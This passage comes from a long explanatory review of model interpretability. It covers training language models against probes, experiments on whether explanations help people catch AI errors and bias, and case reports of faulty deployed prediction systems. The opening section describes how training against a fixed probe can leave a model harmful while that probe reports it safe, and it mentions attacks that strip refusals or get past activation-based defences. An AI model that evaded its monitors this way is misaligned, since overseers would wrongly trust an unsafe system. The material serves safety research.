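They repeated the experiment for honesty on Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. The test measured whether the model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single probe and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes. They chose the best stage of training using the same 100 test prompts, which will have inflated the scores somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the gain of 0.28.

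This study also compares training against updated probes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without using its internals. Given the same pairs, training against the probes achieved a better balance of safety and ability on the Mistral model when data were scarce. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods did about equally well.

Some answers with low harmfulness scores were still poor. The repaired models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. Many other answers, especially from the Mistral model, were garbled text. The probes penalised harmful content, but nothing in the training specified what the model should write instead. Answers stayed coherent and relevant after the honesty training.

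To check whether the properties were still detectable, the researchers trained new linear probes on the repaired models. The scores work as in the CHIVE test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model and property | Before training | After, one probe | After, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
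| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes worked just as well on the models trained against unchanged probes, which were still harmful. Detection therefore remained possible in both cases, but only with a new probe. A developer who kept the original probe as a safety monitor would have concluded that the harmful model was safe.

This check used examples from existing datasets, so the scores show that the repaired models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text written by others, but not how reliably a probe would catch the repaired models' own remaining failures. Probes were much weaker on the prompts used to test honesty, scoring 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

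The repaired models also resisted some attacks. When the researchers tried to strip out refusals again, harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and 0.07, while in the standard Llama model it rose from 0.09 to 0.76. With updated probes, both models did better than their DPO-trained versions against an attack that forces the answer to begin with an agreement. DPO was the most effective defence on Llama against an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the probe training, and the researchers cite earlier work in which attackers got past activation-based defences by optimising against them.

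## Experiments with people: whether explanations help them catch errors and bias

Many organisations have a person review each of a model's recommendations and reject the bad ones, instead of repairing the model before they use it. They hope that explanations will show the reviewer which recommendations are bad. To test this, researchers have to count separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Accuracy and trust are easier to measure, but both can rise while people catch fewer errors.

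### Accuracy, trust and errors caught

Suppose a model makes 100 yes/no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A user reviews them with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 82 |

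Accuracy is 82% with and without the explanations, but the explanations have made the user more willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. If missing an error counts five times as much as rejecting a right recommendation, the weighted total of mistakes rises from 58 to 82.

Accuracy can even improve this way. Let $a$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $r$ the share of right ones that the user accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong ones that the user accepts. Then

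$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w).$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$, accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\,d$, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. With $a = 0.8$, a user whose acceptance rate rises by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong answers gains 6 points of accuracy without getting any better at telling them apart.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is open to this objection. Its participants saw only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, so $a$ was 1 and accuracy measured only their willingness to agree. The study acknowledges that wrong advice might have impaired their performance.

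Trust is an even worse guide, because it is an attitude and people don't always act on it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a study in which explanations with no information about the system could produce about as much trust as real ones.

### A price model that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients. The two models made the same predictions for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour came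 from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten flats were ordinary. The last two were one-bedroom flats, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model priced them far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

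People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. On ordinary flats, though, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because its predictions were more accurate than their own estimates. They also said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not show up in their behaviour.

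People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than people who couldn't. Their estimates for the two-bathroom flat were further from the real sale price. People who had a model, whether or not they could see its coefficients, did worse on that flat than people who had none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results.

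Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, since a screen full of coefficients might distract people from noticing that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is odd. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, because people who could predict the model well had written down a high price before giving their own estimate.

The third experiment removed some of this pressure. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. If $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

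$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the readable two-input model's predictions as to those of the eight-input black box. The harmful effect of the coefficients on the unusual flats also disappeared.

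In the fourth experiment, 800 people saw the two-input model, and none had to guess its predictions. The coefficients again made people worse at correcting the inflated prices, so the effect doesn't depend on anchoring to one's own guess. Some participants also saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and the coefficients made no significant difference for them.

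That message helped more than any view of the model's internals, and a program could produce it from a list of flats without examining the model. The experiments used only one model and one task, and the participants were laypeople who were paid a fixed fee and gained nothing by catching a mistake. But the explanation was about as faithful as an explanation can be, because the coefficients it showed fully specified the model.

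### Data scientists who trusted the charts

People who build models might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant had either SHAP, the feature-attribution method, or a tool that displayed a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

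The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at 38. The researchers asked a question about each fault and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion:

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
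| 1994 data used for present-day predictions | 10 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Two columns holding the same facts about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours | 3 |
| Too few examples to guide improvements | 8 |

On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income, couldn't explain why, and decided that it made sense.

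Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts on which the researchers had switched the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral.

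Many respondents invented reasons for what they saw. One thought the model correctly predicted higher incomes for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit. For every type of chart, at most 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe what the scores meant. Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models over separate explanations. More experienced respondents were less willing to release the model.

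Some participants used the charts well, including one who asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" But every participant worked with a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped or harmed overall. A simple count of ages in the data would also have exposed the planted spike.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include that comparison in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

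They first assessed two patients without help. They then saw six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had made systematically biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy without help was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
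| Standard | Up 2.9 points | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased | Down 11.3 points | Down 9.1 points |

The biased model therefore raised the error rate from 27% to about 38%, and explanations brought it down only to about 36%. This 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no model.

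Clinicians who could diagnose these patients fairly well made more mistakes when they were given bad advice. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over one's own judgement or other evidence. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The trial measured diagnoses made with the advice in view and didn't examine whether clinicians kept the bias afterwards, as the people who judged faces alongside a biased network did.

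A smaller experiment in which the model's advice was sound also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency map added. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

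### Suspecting bias without finding the errors

Explanations sometimes reveal something suspicious, such as a model that relies on gender. Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people make fairer decisions. They had 600 laypeople read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, and the other two each saw the words highlighted by a different model. One model relied on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband", "she" and "dance".

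Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed stereotypes. The models had labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, but the differences were not significant. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words highlighted rejected 4.5 percentage points more recommendations than people who saw job-related words highlighted, but those rejections were no more accurate.

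The study's design explains this result. Of the six women the models labelled as teachers, three were teachers and three were professors. Someone who noticed the gendered words and rejected all six recommendations would correct three errors and introduce three. The highlighting gave good reason to doubt the model, but that reason applied equally to its right and wrong answers.

Even so, the explanations changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mislabelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlighting halved the gap to 9.7 points, partly by increasing the errors about men, while job-related highlighting widened it. A company that measured only this gap might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had learned to spot biased recommendations, when they had only spread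 their mistakes more evenly between women and men.

Participants also rated the model's fairness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 with job-related words and 2.54 with gendered words, although the two models had given identical recommendations. People who rated the model least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest rejected 31%. A vendor could therefore get reviewers to accept more of a model's recommendations by removing obviously gendered words from it, even if its decisions stayed the same. Deck and colleagues similarly point out that a low attribution score for a sensitive feature doesn't establish fairness.

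### Explanations in ordinary language

Language models can give reasons in sentences, which people may find easier to follow than coefficients or heatmaps. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. The AI system combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments, a written explanation, or both.

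Written explanations improved the accuracy of people's decisions by making them follow the advice more often, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The system was right 75% of the time, so by the formula above, someone who accepted 10 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong advice would gain 5 points of accuracy.

Showing the separate assessments also made people follow the advice more, but only when the two agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars to make the system right equally often whether its assessments agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. In many real systems agreement would be evidence, and following the advice more would then be sensible. More worryingly, visible disagreement didn't change people's decisions, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to make them examine the advice more carefully.

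*Critical or Compliant? (2025)* tested people on written chains of reasoning with planted errors and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. People who agreed with it detected fewer errors. They also tended to accept chains with a missing step, apparently because they thought the step was too obvious to state.

Long reasoning traces can also overload users. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks (2026)*, users described the traces as too long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model corrected itself. Some coped by searching the web or comparing the steps with what they already knew. They could have checked claims this way without a trace, although the trace may have helped them choose which ones to check.

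*AI Knows Best? (2025)* cites a more favourable experiment, in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI system was wrong. People were more likely to question the system when text and visual cues conflicted, whereas the conflicting assessments of the used cars did not have this effect. Misleading text combined with misleading visual cues was especially persuasive.

The newer experiments therefore do little to change the older findings. Natural-language explanations can also omit the real cause of a decision, as the hiring models' explanations did by never mentioning race. Even a careful reader can't detect a bias from an explanation that leaves it out.

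### When an explanation is worth checking

Explanations clearly helped people in some earlier experiments. Mishra and colleagues cite one in which feature-importance explanations led people to accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice, and another in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers specifically. Schoeffer and colleagues cite one in which explanations greatly improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. On average, however, the benefit is hard to find. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement. Another analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

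*In Search of Verifiability (2023)* argues that explanations rarely make the combination better than both. Its title names the likely missing ingredient, which is that an explanation should let people verify the answer. A rough calculation shows when a person has reason to do so. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $q$ the chance that checking the explanation would reveal this, $L$ the cost of a missed error and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

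$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time, a missed error takes 40 minutes to fix, and checking catches half of the errors. Checking then saves an average of one minute of correction time, so a sensible user will ignore an explanation that takes two minutes to study.

Suppose a program reports that a company has paid the same bill twice and gives the two invoice numbers as its explanation. Comparing the invoices takes half a minute and almost always settles the question, while finding the duplicate by hand could take a day. This explanation helps because it points to evidence about whether the answer is right. A saliency map on an X-ray shows what influenced the model, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray. Even the invoice numbers can only expose false alarms, not duplicates that the program missed.

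Organisations can also change how people use advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* divides most remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that show how certain the model is. Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, as in the third experiment with flats, belongs to the first group. Mishra and colleagues report that such measures reduce overreliance but require more effort. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest alerting people to unusual cases and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them.

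### Whether the experiments are too unfavourable

A defender of explanations could object that these experiments mostly used brief tasks, inexperienced people or weak explanations. The objection about brief tasks is fair. Participants took about 12 minutes to judge Schoeffer's biographies with explanations, and earned £0.05 for each correct answer. A loan officer who uses the same model for years might learn where it fails, but would also see long runs of correct recommendations, which could make checking feel pointless. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance (2024)* adds that much of the earlier research didn't compare people's decisions with those they would have made without AI, so it can't distinguish mistakes caused by bad advice from mistakes people would have made anyway.

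Inexperience is a weaker explanation for these failures, because Jabbour's participants were clinicians working in their own field and Kaur's had experience of machine learning. The more experienced people in Kaur's survey were more cautious, so training may help, but many of them still approved a model with planted faults.

The objection that the explanations were weak applies best to the medical trials. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making (2023)* reports that most earlier studies used feature-based explanations, and better kinds may exist. But unfaithful explanations can't account for the results with flats or biographies. The flats study showed people the model's own coefficients, and in the biographies study Schoeffer and colleagues chose logistic regression so that the highlighted words would reflect what the model used.

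These participants had to judge one case after another, whereas an expert who reads a model before release can look for a general fault and then test for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms to exploit the fault. They say that this would have been harder with a black box. However, showing participants the same coefficients made them worse at correcting the model's error.

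## Case reports: how faults in deployed prediction systems came to light

Experts have also found faults by examining the workings of models built for real use, and one such discovery kept a group of neural networks from being used on patients. But when a system was already guiding decisions about people, people usually found the fault by checking its results.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk came from an American project of the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the measure used in the CHIVE test, where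 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The researchers found the fault through a less accurate model made of readable rules, which they had also trained, rather than by looking inside a network. One of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death, which reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had received. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same data.

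The team knew several ways to repair the networks, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore kept the networks out of a planned clinical trial and went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

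Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible readable model. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

A reader can view each $f_j$ as a curve and each $f_{ij}$ as a heatmap. With 46 features and 10 pairs of features, the model had an AUC of 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The slide deck *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. An expert can repair the model by deleting or redrawing a curve.

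Held-out data could not have exposed these faults, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. It can't confirm the repairs either, because an edit that makes asthma raise the predicted risk would probably make the model less accurate on those test patients. The paper reports no trial of an edited model. Caruana also points out in his slides that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict who will die under existing care. But a hospital that is deciding whom to treat has to remove the pattern. The curve shows what the model learned, but judging whether that is a fault requires knowing what the prediction is for.

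Outside testing might have worked as well. A tester could take patients' records, change one feature at a time and see whether the predicted risk moves in a surprising direction. With 46 features this is a small job, even for a neural network, though it could miss patterns that involve several features at once. Reading a model also gets harder as it grows. Caruana and colleagues built a similar model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 features. They looked at the predictions for three patients, and at the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than trying to examine the whole model.

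### A tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted or suspected, which they reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both did very well on test pictures of horses.

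The researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature-attribution method. It divides the model's score $f(x)$ among the $d$ parts of the input so that the shares add up to the whole:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{d} R_p = f(x).$$

For one picture, the neural network's largest shares were on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's were on the lower left corner, which had a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

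In the experiments with planted hospital tags, saliency maps worked best for people who already suspected the tag. In this case, a heatmap raised the suspicion and cutting and pasting confirmed it, which is a clear success for inspection. However, the tag was fairly easy to spot because it was a distinct object in one corner.

The same researchers missed another shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding, which was usually plain blue. They found this only by using SpRAy, a program that computes heatmaps for a whole set of pictures, groups similar ones and measures how distinct the groups are. The aeroplane heatmaps fell into very distinct groups, so the researchers looked more closely. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's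 answers.

The team also noticed from heatmaps that a network playing a pinball game scored by nudging the table and ignored the flippers, which anyone watching it play could have seen. All of these were research models, and the team did not go beyond diagnosing their faults.

### X-ray models for COVID-19

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

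The first clear sign of trouble was that the models did well on held-out images from their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on external test images from Spanish hospitals. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the other dataset led to a similar drop. A simpler model, a logistic regression on features from a pre-trained network, had as large a gap as the full network.

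DeGrave and colleagues then used explanations to find out why. Saliency maps often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

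To check these leads, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images. This changed the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also moved the collarbone region to the top of an image, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude from this work that hospitals should require explanations before they use such models. Their best argument is that testing on external data can miss a shortcut that is also present in the training data. The difference in how patients were positioned appeared in both datasets, and the saliency maps had highlighted the shoulders. Their example of patients' sex is weaker, since they showed that a network can recognise sex in both datasets but not that the COVID-19 models relied on it.

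Even so, tests on external images showed that the models were unreliable before anyone had drawn a saliency map, and that was reason enough for a hospital to reject them. The maps helped to identify the causes, and tests on altered images confirmed them. The researchers recommend better data, collected and processed as it would be in the clinic.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If one can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut, though the method only finds properties that someone thought to test. It found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by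 medical professionals.

A systematic review conducted a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites this review and gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Cost in place of need

A widely used American health-care algorithm selected patients for extra help with complex conditions by predicting how much their care would cost. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' medical records and found a fault that no heatmap would have exposed. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a model that predicted cost accurately underestimated what Black patients needed.

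Race wasn't among the inputs, so an attribution score for race would have been zero. The fault was the choice to predict cost. When the researchers predicted measures of health instead, the disparity shrank. A plain statement of what the algorithm predicted could have prompted someone to question that choice earlier, without access to the algorithm's weights.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

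Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression with fixed coefficients, a readable type of model, but Epic kept it proprietary. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when researchers tested the model on their own hospitals' patients, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of these tests in 2021.

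Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list possible causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*: the model used antibiotics as a predictor, Epic had judged it against non-clinical labels, and it didn't transfer well between hospitals. A doctor who read the list of inputs might have noticed the problem with antibiotics, since prescribing them usually means someone already suspects an infection. But nobody could have told from the coefficients how well the model would work at a particular hospital.

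Epic's 2022 replacement adds up many decision trees, so it is harder to read, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with each alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

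The less readable model did better at every site, which shows that a developer can repair a system while making it harder to understand. It doesn't show that trees predict better than regression, because Epic also changed the training and the definition of sepsis. The repair is incomplete. When Wong and colleagues counted only sepsis that began within four hours of a warning, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 warnings to find one true case. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

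### Rotterdam

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, the city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture, and its 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills. *rotterdam risk scores*, a project based on the same material, identifies the model as gradient-boosted decision trees. The city trained it on 12,707 past investigations. People with high scores could face an investigation that included a home visit, and they could lose their benefits over small errors in their paperwork.

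Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED used freedom-of-information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that city officials also sent the journalists key information by accident. The journalists rebuilt the system, tested it, and found that it discriminated by gender and ethnicity. Language skill was one possible stand-in for ethnicity. The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

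The Lighthouse journalists learned how the algorithm treated different people by running it, although Lighthouse describes its work as taking the algorithm apart from the inside rather than just analysing inputs and outputs. Running it required only a working copy and realistic profiles. Access still mattered because it gave the journalists every input and the records behind the model.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that someone could have spotted the biases before the city used the model, by scrutinising its categories. This is plausible for gender and language, which anyone could have seen on the list of inputs. It is less certain that removing such categories would have made the model fair.

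According to PS News (2023), the city paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. Van Schie and colleagues credit the journalists' 2023 report with ending the system. Both accounts can be right if the city paused the model first and gave it up only in 2023.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

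Amsterdam tried to avoid such mistakes when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model for choosing which new welfare applications staff should investigate. *Lighthouse Reports' Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a detailed audit, identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model used for pneumonia in Caruana's slides. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and flagged any application with a score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

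Openness about the inputs helped somewhat. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that the team presented an early version to a council of residents and interest groups. The council objected to year of birth as a risk factor, among other things, and the team removed variables that might discriminate. The council still wanted the city to stop the project.

The city then ran the model on past applications and had staff check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse gives these results for the original model:

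| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because needless investigations harm people. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. But non-Dutch applicants fared better on the measure in the last row of the table, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

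No model can equalise every such measure if one group really submits more faulty applications, unless it makes no mistakes. Let $b$ be the share of a group's applications that are faulty, $t$ the share of those that the model flags, and $d$ the share of flags that are wrong. The share of sound applications that it wrongly flags is then

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{d}{1-d}\cdot t.$$

Suppose a model flags 60% of the faulty applications in each of two groups, and a third of its flags in each group are wrong. If half the applications in one group are faulty, the model wrongly flags 30% of that group's sound applications. If a fifth are faulty in the other group, it wrongly flags 7.5% of the sound ones. Someone has to decide which of these rates should be equal across groups, and a readable model doesn't make that decision easier.

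To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others among applications worth investigating, and did the reverse among sound applications. This required records of nationality but no explanation of the model. The gap between the two nationality groups closed on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants.

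In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. *Pulitzer Center's Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse's audit give the following comparison of who was more likely to receive a wrong flag:

| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
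| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting | About equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The reversal may partly be chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. In its own evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, which fits this estimate better than a firm claim that the bias had reversed.

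Accounts also differ on whether the model worked. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags. Lighthouse found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to find faulty applications. It flagged more people partly because over half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this, but not the bias.

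In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the city's earlier claim that the model treated almost all groups more equally than staff did. Amsterdam estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a review by Deloitte. The city has gone back to using its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

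Smart Check was easy to interpret, which helped people remove questionable inputs. The remaining bias became visible only when the city counted wrong flags for each group. The city acted on those counts and stopped the system after one pilot. Lighthouse could check much of the work without seeing any applicant's record, because the city ran the tests and returned totals for eight demographic comparisons. The check was limited because the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

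### Who uses explanations, and which cases become public

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 30 people from some 20 organisations about how they used explanations, and held about 20 more interviews with data scientists who hoped to start using them. Most explanations in use went to engineers who were debugging a model, not to the people affected by its decisions. This finding matches what the auditors found in Rotterdam, where people didn't know whether the algorithm had flagged them. The interviews took place before companies widely adopted language models, so they aren't a guide to current practice.

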